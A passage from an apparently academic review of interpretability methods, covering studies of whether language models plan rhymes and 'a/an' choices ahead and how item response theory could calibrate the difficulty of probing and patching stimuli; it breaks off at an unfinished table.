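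A null should repeat the whole analysis. For a probe, that means refitting at every layer and selecting the best layer again after each shuffle of the labels. Gröger's guarantee requires items that are interchangeable under the null, so a study with ten rewordings of each question should keep each question's rewordings together when shuffling. Shuffling can't show whether the probe relies on a surface cue, so the study still needs a text baseline.

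For measures based on distance or cosine, researchers can compute the score with and without the few directions of largest variance. They should decide in advance on a rule for removing directions and apply it at every model size, since removing more directions in some models than in others could produce almost any trend.

To look for items that behave differently by model family or size, researchers can group the items by the cue they offer and plot one curve per group. For example, they can separate prompts with benchmark formatting from prompts without it. They should do this grouping before seeing any scores. If the curves have different shapes, their average has no single meaning, and researchers should report them separately. To tell an effect of size from an effect of family, researchers need at least two sizes from each family, with some overlap in size between families.

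## Planning ahead for a word: one ability, three different scaling curves

Three studies from 2026 tested whether language models prepare for a word before writing it, and each found a different trend with size. Maar, Paperno and colleagues, in *What's the Plan?*, found such planning in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that Qwen-3 models reliably wrote "an" in preparation for "accountant" only at 14 billion parameters and above. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, found that one model out of 14, Gemma-3-27B, relied on information stored at the line break of a poem, while a larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, did not.

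The three studies used tasks of different difficulty and required different kinds of evidence. These differences may explain much of the disagreement over whether planning begins at 1 billion parameters, at 14 billion, or in a single odd model.

### Forward and backward planning

All three follow up a 2025 experiment at Anthropic. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Components that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, the token that ends the first line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the middle of the line as well as the end.

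A model could also improvise, writing most of the line freely and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. To tell planning from improvising, researchers distinguish forward from backward planning. In forward planning, an earlier hidden state contains information about a later word and helps produce it. In backward planning, that information also shapes the words in between, so that the planned word fits. Hanna and Ameisen use the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and may need that representation to answer correctly. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

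### Steering 23 models towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues collected first lines of couplets from ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "king" or with "light". To push a model from one family to another, they computed a steering vector:

vector = 1.5 × (average hidden state for the new rhyme − average hidden state for the old rhyme)

They added this vector to the hidden state of a single token at the end of the first line and let the model write the second line. For each model, they used the layer and position where steering worked best and sampled 50 second lines for each of 20 test prompts per rhyme family.

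In most models, steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines had the correct one. In the models that rhymed worst, such as the 1-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3, steered lines had the new rhyme clearly less often than ordinary lines had the correct one. Larger models generally rhymed more often, but even the smallest responded to steering.

Every model responded to steering on the last word of the first line, but this test is easy to pass. That word sets the rhyme, so a model that improvises, looking back at the word only when it has to produce a rhyme, would respond too.

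Another of their tests comes closer to backward planning. The researchers took a couplet that ends "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the first line and the word "trick", and asked the model to complete what was left. If the model had built the line towards an "-ick" rhyme, it should now produce an "-ick" word more often than chance. They estimated chance for each model from how often it produced words from the other rhyme families. All the models scored above chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

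This is decent evidence that the model adapts the words in between, though topic may contribute. Lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness and light, so a vector averaged over them may encode the topic as well as the sound. A second line about darkness would then lead to "night" even if the model had not planned a rhyme.

A difference between models reappears in a harder version of the steering test. Maar and colleagues steered towards one of two rhyming words, "night" or "light", instead of towards a whole rhyme family. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The comparison covers only two models and one prompt, but it fits the idea that the main test was too easy to separate the models.

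Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, objects that a fixed multiplier of 1.5 doesn't push every model equally. The steering vector's length was 4 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 116 in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. These lengths alone don't show how unequal the pushes were, because hidden states also differ in size between models, and the same vector disturbs larger hidden states less. But Jacopin also found that steering could raise the rhyme rate in one model family and lower it in another, even with vectors of equal length. The steering rates are therefore better evidence that each model can be redirected than that one model plans more than another.

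### "A" or "an" before the noun

Hanna and Ameisen used a task in which backward planning affects a single word. A model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to continue with "an", because the word after that is likely to be "accountant". The test has 458 descriptions, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always writes "a" gets 77 per cent right without any planning, so they report results for "a" and "an" separately.

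When "a" was the correct word, all the models wrote it more than 80 per cent of the time. On the "an" items, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters wrote "a" every time. The success rate then rose at 4 and 8 billion parameters and passed 80 per cent at 14 billion. With 105 items, a rate of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so sampling noise can't explain a rise from zero.

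When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the smaller models often produced the intended word, so their failure doesn't come from not knowing the noun. A companion task shows this more clearly. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should write "is 1". When the researchers supplied the verb "is", every model gave the right number. When the small models had to produce the verb themselves, they wrote "are" and then often the correct number, as in "there are 1 dog".

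Hanna and Ameisen looked for preparation inside the models using transcoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an MLP's output as a sum of a few active components called features. Many features respond to one recognizable concept, such as accounting. The researchers searched for features that are active before the article and favour the coming noun. Models that had succeeded on "an" items did worse when these features were switched off. When the researchers multiplied the features by five in models that had failed, those models wrote "an" far more often, including at 4 and 8 billion parameters. Randomly chosen features did not produce this improvement.

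The two smallest models seldom had any active planning features. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many when they got "an" right and far fewer when they got it wrong, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases. Planning therefore seems to increase across a range of sizes in which the smallest models score zero and the middle ones are unreliable.

Counting only the model's top choice makes such growth easy to miss. Suppose a model's habit of writing "a" is worth 3 units of log-odds, and preparation for the noun adds s units in favour of "an". The probability of "an", compared with "a", is then 1 / (1 + exp(3 − s)):

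| Preparation s | Probability of "an" | Model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | a |
| 1 | 0.12 | a |
| 2 | 0.27 | a |
| 4 | 0.73 | an |

In this invented example, the first three models all score zero, although preparation increases from each model to the next. A strong habit of writing "a" can cause this kind of task floor even when the models don't lack knowledge. The same habit makes the "a" items too easy. Changing the planning features had almost no effect on those items, because the models would have written "a" anyway.

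Models of 1 to 3 billion parameters can do this kind of planning on easier material. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the choice between "a" and "an" in Wikipedia sentences, using one model each from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. They learned a linear map from the hidden state just before the article to the state from which the model predicts the word after it. At the best layers, the top five words decoded this way included the word that actually followed the article about 90 per cent of the time, far more often than at randomly chosen positions. They then changed only the component of the hidden state that marks whether the coming word starts with a vowel sound, which switched the model's choice of article in 84 to 90 per cent of cases.

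Kim and Lee kept only sentences in which the model predicted both the article and the next word correctly, so their experiment can't show how often small models succeed. It does show that a model with 1 billion parameters can look ahead to a noun and use its sound to choose the article. Qwen-3's score of zero at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters is therefore poor evidence that models of that size can't plan, although Kim and Lee didn't test any Qwen-3 models.

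### A rhyme without a run-up

In couplets, the planned word is several words away. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets from their first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the second line took the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, which counts as forward planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

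To test for backward planning, the researchers took two versions of the second line, one written while steering the model towards a new rhyme and one written without steering, and removed the last word from each. They then had the model finish both versions while steering it towards the new rhyme. It chose a word with that rhyme about equally often in each case, so the steered line had not prepared for the rhyme any better than the original had. The features they traced suggest that the model instead retrieves the sound it needs from the first line near the end of the second, prompted by features that mark the approaching line end.

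Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models and found backward planning in all of them, but their criterion differs a good deal from Hanna and Ameisen's. Maar's test hides the first line, removes the steering and measures only whether the rhyme appears more often than chance. In Hanna and Ameisen's test the steering stays on, which pushes the model towards the new rhyme in both versions and could mask a modest contribution from the words before the rhyme. Their results for larger models did lean towards backward planning, and in those models steering also changed the middle of the line more than random sampling did.

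Hanna and Ameisen applied an even stricter test to ordinary prose. They strengthened features that favour a particular word, such as "night" or "dream", while the model continued a children's story. To count as a success, the output had to contain the word, stay coherent and adapt the text before the word, as in "had a recurring dream". Larger models adapted the text more often, but even at 14 billion parameters, at most 10 per cent of outputs met all three conditions.

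### Present at the line break, unused in most models

In Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, Ma and Rui used probes to test whether the newline encodes the coming rhyme, and activation patching to test whether the model uses that information.

Their probes used the hidden state at the newline to predict the rhyming word that the model would write, on average eight tokens later. They trained each probe on 1,000 couplets and tested it on 200. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline that uses only word frequencies, which they treated as chance level. The newline probes did far better in couplets.

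To compare model sizes, Ma and Rui subtracted probe accuracy at the first token of the second line from probe accuracy at the newline, using the layer where this gap was largest. In Gemma-3, the gap rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the 95 per cent intervals for the gap included zero for models up to 8 billion parameters, but the largest model in each family had a clearly positive gap.

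With 200 test couplets, such an interval extends up to about 0.1 on either side. Picking the layer with the largest gap also favours positive values, so a gap of 0.11 is weak evidence on its own. Noise can't account for a gap of 0.38, though. The flat stretch in the smaller Llama models may be due to too little data. It could also be due to the subtraction, because a model that keeps the rhyme available at both positions would have a gap of zero, however well the probes did.

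A probe can also score well at the newline when the model has no plan. The newline can attend to the last word of the first line, which largely determines the rhyme. A copy of that word at the newline would be enough for the probe to succeed, even if the model never used the copy.

For the patching test, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that differ in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and moved hidden states from one run into the other. They sampled 20 second lines per pair and counted how often these rhymed with the other first line. The table gives the percentages for selected models, with 95 per cent intervals, when Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states at every layer.

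| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1 (0–5) | 7 (3–14) |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76 (67–83) | 1 (0–5) |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 37 (28–47) | 1 (0–5) |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90 (83–94) | 0 (0–4) |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85 (77–91) | 67 (57–75) |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79 (70–86) | 0 (0–4) |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75 (66–82) | 2 (1–7) |

Patching one layer at a time gave the same pattern. In Gemma-3-27B, the newline effect peaked at 0.63 (0.48 to 0.78) at layer 33, while the effect of the last word dropped sharply around layer 30. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the word to the newline. As controls, the researchers patched the last word with either a vector of zeros or a hidden state from an unrelated sentence. The other rhyme almost never appeared, so the chance level is close to zero.

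The last-word column shows which near-zero newline scores are informative. Qwen3-0.6B hardly rhymes and barely responds even to a patch at the last word, so its low newline score is a task floor. Llama-3-70B follows a patch at the last word in 75 per cent of lines and one at the newline in 2 per cent, so it can clearly do the task and its low newline score is informative.

The intervals in the table are too narrow because they treat 100 lines as independent, although the lines came from only five pairs of prompts. When Ma and Rui resampled whole pairs, one layer at a time, the interval for Gemma-3-12B shrank to exactly zero because newline patching had worked on none of its five pairs. Resampling always gives zero in that case, so the interval doesn't rule out an effect. If newline patching worked on a quarter of all possible pairs, a sample of five would still include none of them 24 per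 cent of the time.

A larger experiment on a smaller model also found no clear effect. Jacopin patched the newline in Gemma 2 2B and sampled 1,260 lines from seven pairings of prompts. The rhyme switched in 11 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment could have detected switching in as few as about 1.4 per cent of lines. The model produced its own correct rhyme in only 28 per cent of lines, so even a perfect patch could hardly have switched the rhyme much more often than that. The two newline states differed measurably, so the newline does encode the last word of the line before it, even though replacing it had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

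Outside poetry, too, a model can encode information about a coming word but make little use of it. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained probes to predict which of four common animals would appear. In some models the probes did well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy averaged over the four animals) of 0.6 to 0.7. But when they replaced the final hidden states of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to another animal, the model switched to that animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

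Failed probes are just as inconclusive. In an experiment from Sion's *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe for the path a model had not chosen got 2 per cent of paired cases right, while a baseline given only the text and the choice got 19.5 per cent. Sion concludes only that this probe didn't find the path.

Patching can fail in a similar way. When a researcher patches the newline, the original last word is still in the text, and the model can attend to it. In Gemma 3 27B, Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to one of the two positions at a time, and the model still planned well whichever was blocked. If newline patching has no effect, that therefore means the newline doesn't override the last word. A more sensitive test on Llama-3-70B would both patch the newline and block attention to the last word. If the rhyme then changed to match the patched newline, that position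 would hold a usable copy of the rhyme information that the model normally doesn't need.

### A tentative order of difficulty

Tests can be roughly ranked by difficulty without relying on the size of the smallest model that passes each one. Ranking them by that size would make it circular to explain the size trends by difficulty. A test is easier if the model's default answer is already correct, if the planned word comes next rather than a whole line later, and if it requires only a rhyme family rather than one exact word. The criterion for passing also matters, because redirecting the final word is easier than showing that the words before it have adapted.

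| Test, from easier to harder | Flat stretch | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| "A" before a consonant (Hanna and Ameisen) | above 80 per cent at every size | task ceiling: the default answer is right |
| New rhyme after patching the last word (Ma and Rui) | 75 to 87 per cent in Llama-3 from 3 to 70 billion | probably a task ceiling |
| "Is" before "1" (Hanna and Ameisen) | perfect from 8 billion | task ceiling |
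| "An" before a vowel (Hanna and Ameisen) | zero at 0.6 and 1.7 billion | task floor |
| Second line adapted to a new rhyme (Hanna and Ameisen) | little effect up to 14 billion | possibly a task floor |
| New rhyme after patching the newline (Ma and Rui) | near zero in Llama-3 from 1 to 70 billion | unexplained |

The ceiling for last-word patching is below 100 per cent because no patch can make a model rhyme more reliably than it normally does, and because the pronouncing dictionary used for scoring misses some valid rhymes. The couplet result is a less certain floor than the "an" result because nobody has shown that the steered lines would adapt in a larger Qwen model.

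The newline result can't confidently be placed in this order. If the test were merely hard, the most able models should pass it first. Yet Maar and colleagues could strongly steer the rhyme from the newline in only two model sizes, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and Llama-3-70B fails the corresponding patching test. A researcher extrapolating from Gemma 3 at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters would have wrongly forecast zero at 27 billion, though the same forecast from the smaller Llama models would have been right at 70 billion.

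Tokenization doesn't explain the difference either. Qwen and Llama treat the comma and the newline as one token, while Gemma splits them into two. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also split them and show no effect.

### One scale or several

Another explanation is that families of models solve these tasks by different mechanisms. If so, the tests don't measure a single planning ability and have no common order of difficulty. Hanna and Ameisen lean toward this explanation because they found that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the common constructions where planning helps prediction most. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads carry much of the rhyme plan but contribute little when the model plans an answer to a question. Ustaomeroglu et al. (2026), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, also found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task.

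Training can even reverse which of two tasks is easier. Qwen-3 models trained to follow instructions master "is" before "1" at 8 billion parameters, but "an" before a vowel only at 14 billion. The base models do better than the instruction-trained ones on "an" from 1.7 billion parameters up, but none, up to 14 billion, reaches a high success rate on "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that instruction training includes more arithmetic, while the "an" items look more like ordinary text. Because no single difficulty value per task fits both groups, the tasks show differential item functioning between two versions of the same models.

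However, Maar and colleagues found that all their rhyming measures correlate across models, which a single underlying ability would explain. Model size alone could also produce that correlation, as it can with benchmark scores. When the researchers kept only cases in which the model rhymed reliably, some of the measures diverged.

A common scale could still plausibly cover a narrower set of tests. Within the instruction-tuned Qwen-3 family, success on "is" and "an" rises with size, and the planning features grow more active before the answers become reliable. The newline test seems instead to measure where a model keeps the rhyme. Running the "an" task on the models that Ma and Rui patched would help settle this. If Llama-3-70B passed it easily, its zero result at the newline could not be due to a general inability to plan.

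## Calibrating the difficulty of stimuli for internal measures

The planning tests are ordered by judgement, from writing "a" before a consonant to patching the newline. Calibration would replace that judgement with an estimated difficulty for every stimulus. Researchers already use language models' answers to calibrate benchmark questions, but no published study seems to have fitted an item response model to the outputs of probes or patches.

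The closest precedents use classifiers other than probes. *β³-IRT* (Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2019) treats machine-learning classifiers as test-takers and data points as items, and *FIBER* (2026) does the same with programs that detect machine-written text. Probes are classifiers too, so the method should also work for them. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does use probes, which predict answers to individual questionnaire items from the hidden states of nine models. It compares the correlations between the resulting scales with those found in people, but doesn't estimate the items' difficulty.

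### One response per model and stimulus

An item response model needs a table with one row per model and one column per item. The contents of a cell depend on the measure:

| Measure | Item | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, right or wrong | one stimulus | 1 if the probe picks the right label, otherwise 0 |
| Probe, fractional | one stimulus | the probability the probe gives to the right label |
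| Activation patching | one pair of prompts | whether, or how often, the output switches |
| Continuous score | one stimulus | the score itself, such as a cosine gap |

Right-or-wrong responses are the simplest, but a probe with two labels to choose from is right half the time by luck. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025), which treats classifiers as test-takers, keeps the guessing parameter for this reason. When ability equals difficulty and discrimination is 1, a response provides information of 0.25 without guessing, 0.18 with six labels and 0.08 with two. A true-or-false probe therefore needs about three times as many responses as a test without guessing to provide the same information, so a task with more labels is better where the subject allows it.

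For activation patching, the item is a pair of prompts, and the researcher has to define success. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found little consensus on such details, so a study should at least use the same definition at every model size. If the model samples several outputs, the cell holds a count of successes. Ma and Rui's rhyme experiment would give a count out of 20 for each of five pairs. More samples would give a more precise estimate of how one model responds to one pair, but the study would still have only five items.

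Some researchers keep only the prompts on which the model already behaves correctly, as Kim and Lee did. Each model then has its own set of items, and a weak model's set will tend to contain the easy ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording both ordinary success and patching success for every pair.

A continuous score has no right answer. A cutoff would turn it into one at the cost of information. The alternative is a linear model,

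score = a(θ − b) + noise

which keeps the information but has no upper limit, so it describes a score near its ceiling badly. It also requires a score that means the same at every model size.

AUROC can't be calibrated item by item. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive stimulus gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen negative one, so each model has one number for the whole set. A researcher could compute, for each positive stimulus, the share of negatives that score lower, but that share depends on which negatives are in the set. A test prompt might outrank 90 per cent of ordinary prompts but only 50 per cent of ordinary prompts that resemble tests. Swapping the first group for the second would make the test prompt seem harder, although neither it nor the model had changed. Correlations and R² have the same drawback because they depend on the spread of the whole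 set. Both evaluation-awareness studies report AUROC, but computing it requires a probe score for every prompt, and those scores could be used in a calibration.

### Probabilities or right-or-wrong responses

If a probe gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on one stimulus and 0.55 on another, it gets both right, yet the second is evidently harder. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use such fractional responses from language models' answers. They fit the two-parameter model by minimizing, over all cells,

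loss = −[q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)]

where q is the probability that the language model gave to the right answer and P is the value that the item response model predicts. When q is 0 or 1, this is the usual loss for right-or-wrong responses, so one fit can combine both kinds.

In their simulations, the error in the item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models for both probabilities and right-or-wrong responses, but it was always smaller for probabilities. With 100 models already giving right-or-wrong responses, adding 50 models with probabilities helped slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong responses.

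The simulations assume that the probabilities are correct on average and less noisy than right-or-wrong responses, but this may not hold for real probabilities. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared the two formats on real answers and found that right-or-wrong responses predicted held-out data better, which it attributes to noisy and poorly calibrated probabilities. Takayama and Shimizu had both kinds of record on MMLU for 22 models, and the right-or-wrong records tended to give higher ability estimates. This is partly because a model that always gives the right option a probability of 0.6 averages 0.6 when scored by probability and 1 when scored right or wrong.

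The same would happen with probes. A strong penalty on a probe's weights pulls its probabilities towards 0.5, so the probe would seem less able than a lightly penalized one that gets the same stimuli right. If the best penalty changes with model size, the scale changes too. Platt scaling, which corrects the probabilities by fitting a logistic curve on separate examples, should remove most of this distortion. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) already applies it to probes, though not for item calibration. Takayama and Shimizu's formula for P also lacks the lower limit of 0.5 that a two-label probe needs.

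Chen and colleagues model probabilities with a beta distribution and place ability and difficulty between 0 and 1. On a log-odds scale, their expected response follows the same formula as the two-parameter model, so the new curve adds little for probing studies. Their model's more useful feature is that it allows negative discrimination, which means that abler classifiers do worse on an item. They found that this can identify noisy items, and in a probing study it could flag mislabeled stimuli.

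### The probe is part of the test-taker

Researchers train a new probe for each model, so the estimated ability is a property of the model, layer, probe and training examples together. Lugoloobi and colleagues' results show how much the choice of probe can matter. Before a model had written anything, their probes predicted whether it would solve a problem. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, a linear probe's AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. The AUROC of a small neural network trained on the same hidden states fell from 0.79 to 0.67, then rose to 0.76.

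Some of the difference may be noise, since each score averages three datasets, one of which has only 30 test problems. At high effort the model missed two of those 30 problems.

Which layer appears to perform better also depends on the test items. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* trained probes to predict the difficulty of competition problems in 21 languages. Probes on late layers were more accurate in the language they had been trained on, while probes on early layers transferred better to other languages.

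Cross-fitting prevents a probe from scoring well on stimuli it has memorized:

1. Split the stimuli into five parts, keeping rewordings of one stimulus together.
2. Train the probe on four parts, and choose the layer and penalty using only those four.
3. Record its responses to the fifth part.
4. Repeat until every part has been the fifth.

Every stimulus then has a response from a probe that was not trained on it. Probing studies often do something close to this. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) used five-fold cross-validation but chose the best layer and token position by the same score they reported, which inflates that score somewhat.

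To separate the model's contribution from the probe's, which cross-fitting doesn't do, a researcher could train ten probes per model, each on a random half of the training examples, and estimate ability from each. If ability differs by 0.3 units between two model sizes but has a standard deviation of 0.4 between probes on the same model, a comparison based on one probe per model is weak evidence that the models differ. No one has yet fitted abilities to repeated probes like these.

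The probe's training examples can also affect which stimuli look hard. Kordi and colleagues sorted benchmark questions into ten groups by Rasch difficulty, fine-tuned language models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. The models improved most on groups of similar difficulty. On distant groups they sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning, whether the training questions were easier or harder. If probes behave like fine-tuned models, a probe trained on easy stimuli will make hard stimuli look harder than they are for the model being probed.

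Probes trained on easy questions may still work on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues in which training on easy data, including training linear probes, did nearly as well on hard questions as training on hard data. Whether or not they do, giving every part of the cross-fit the same mix of difficulties is a precaution that takes little effort.

### Ten models where calibration needs hundreds

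Scaling studies of internal measures typically have 5 to 15 models. Even if a researcher knew every ability exactly and every item were well matched to the models, the standard error of one item's difficulty would be 2/√N with N models and no guessing:

| Models | Standard error, no guessing | Standard error, two-label probe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.55 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
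| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Tests for people reach the bottom of this table. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) used difficulties from student records, dropped questions with fewer than 200 responses, and had an average standard error of 0.061. AI researchers sometimes have far less data. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to 24 language models and 400 problems, where the standard error would be at least about 0.4. With ten models, the difficulty estimate for a single stimulus is precise enough to do little more than separate very easy stimuli from very hard ones.

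Calibrating on the models under study is also circular. Suppose every model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 stimuli right. A researcher labels the stimuli that the largest model got wrong as the hard set and plots every model's score on it. The largest model scores 0 and the others about 0.5, so ability appears to collapse at the largest size. If the researcher collected new responses to the same stimuli, the largest model would score about 0.5 too.

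One remedy is to leave the test-taker out of the difficulty estimate. *Beyond Literacy* (2026), a study of how well people read charts, computed each question's Rasch difficulty from everyone except the person whose answer was being predicted. With five models, that leaves only four to estimate from. It is better to use a separate set of calibration models. The researcher estimates difficulties on that set, fixes them, and then estimates the abilities of the models under study. Kordi and colleagues did this with behavioural data for the newer models they had left out of their fit. A probing study would have to extract hidden states and train probes on dozens of extra models, which is practical for small models but takes a lot of compute for large ones.

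The calibration models should also differ from one another. Of the 1,000 models that Paquin and Jain used, 869 were distinct, and they came from only 50 combinations of base family and size. Difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.992. But a random split puts variants of the same base model in both halves, so the correlation is better evidence that the difficulties hold for other models in the same families than that they hold for a new family. Takayama and Shimizu also warn that related models may not be independent. Querying one model repeatedly doesn't solve this, since it reduces the noise in that model's responses without adding another model.

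Training checkpoints are a tempting source of extra respondents, because they are cheap and range from weak to strong. They are also close relatives. If a study uses m checkpoints from each training run, and their deviations from the item response model correlate at r on the same item, then N checkpoints are worth only

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Twenty checkpoints from each of five runs make 100 respondents. These are equivalent to 34 independent respondents if the correlation r between checkpoints from the same run is 0.1, and to fewer than 10 if r is 0.5.

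Lugoloobi and Russell treated every saved step of one training run as an independent model. After they removed the overall trend, steps with a stronger probe for human-rated difficulty had higher accuracy on mathematics problems (p < 0.001). Neighbouring steps share nearly all their training, so the p-value probably understates the real uncertainty.

A stimulus that models master late in training isn't necessarily one that only large models master. Before using checkpoints for calibration, a researcher should check that the stimuli fall in roughly the same order of difficulty across checkpoints as across finished models of different sizes. Nobody seems to have tried this for an internal measure.

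### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Human ratings would save the trouble of calibrating on models, and hidden states do encode them. Lugoloobi and Russell trained linear probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty of problems from three sources. For the AMC, a school mathematics competition, and Codeforces, a programming contest site, the ratings came from human results. For GSM8K they came from language models' results. The study fitted a power law to the gap between each model's score and a perfect one,

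1 − ρ = C · N^(−α)

where ρ is the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty and N is now the number of parameters. The exponent α was 0.045 for AMC, 0.066 for Codeforces and 0.020 for GSM8K. A tenfold larger model thus closes about 10, 14 and 5 per cent of the gap. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than model difficulty, and that the encoding of model difficulty improves little with size.

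Their results for single families are less tidy. These are the scores for instruction-tuned models:

| Model | AMC (human) | Codeforces (human) | GSM8K (models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0.504 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.860 | 0.734 | 0.533 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.757 | 0.549 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.851 | 0.612 | 0.526 |
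| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.841 | 0.612 | 0.532 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.847 | 0.629 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.849 | 0.616 | 0.504 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.850 | 0.720 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.880 | 0.698 | 0.527 |

In Llama, all three scores rise at every step, including the one for model-rated difficulty. In Qwen, the GSM8K score is flat throughout, but the AMC score is also flat up to 32 billion parameters. Pooling the families hides this disagreement. With 500 questions, a GSM8K score has a standard error of about 0.035, so neither family's GSM8K trend is certain. The comparison also mixes the source of the ratings with the subject matter, since competition problems differ from school arithmetic in much more than who rated them.

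Lugoloobi and colleagues removed that confusion in 2026 by using both kinds of rating on the same AMC problems. Model difficulty was now the model's own success rate over repeated attempts. The table gives the rank correlations for a linear probe and for a baseline that uses only word frequencies in the problem text:

| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Words only | Model difficulty: probe | Words only |
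|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Human difficulty is easier to decode from the hidden states, but much of it can be predicted from the wording alone. The 2025 scores on AMC rise with model size from 0.82 to 0.89, but a wording baseline in the low 0.7s leaves much less headroom than it appears from the raw scores.

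Lugoloobi and colleagues take the fall from 0.58 to 0.40 as a sign that the model's signal of its own success is fragile and gets harder to read as reasoning increases. But the word baseline, which doesn't use hidden states, fell by an even larger proportion, so at least part of the decline probably comes from the success rates being predicted. As reasoning effort rises, the model solves more problems and its success rates bunch together near 1. With only five attempts per problem, luck then accounts for more of the remaining differences. This task ceiling in the labels lowers the maximum score any probe can reach.

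The correlation between the probe's predictions of model difficulty and human ratings of difficulty also fell, from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort, though noisier labels may have contributed to this drop too. GPT-OSS wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it solved them reliably.

*From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) found a similar split using questions from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, and the test makers' difficulty levels. People do markedly worse on the harder levels, but the language models showed no clear drop. Kordi and colleagues also found that school grade levels and expert ratings were a poor match for model difficulty.

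A human rating can be a good target for a probe but a poor estimate of the difficulty b. Difficulties estimated from models' answers may also be wrong for an internal measure, because a model can encode information without using it, as Llama-3-70B seems to do with the rhyme at the newline. The responses used for calibration should therefore come from the internal measure itself.

### Predicting difficulty from design features

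A study with ten models can't estimate 200 separate difficulties well, but it may not have to. The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer introduced in 1973, computes difficulty from features of the item:

b = w₀ + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

The researcher specifies each item's features q and estimates the weights w from the responses. *Item Response Theory for NLP* (2024), a tutorial, illustrates this with addition problems. If problems were ranked by number of digits alone, 111111111 + 333333333 would be among the hardest, but it is easy because it needs no carrying and its digits repeat. The tutorial therefore adds carrying and the variety of digits as features.

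For planning tests, the features might be the distance to the planned word in tokens (q₁) and whether the model's default answer is wrong (q₂, either 0 or 1). Suppose that the weights come out as w₀ = −1, w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 1.5:

| Stimulus | Distance | Default wrong? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
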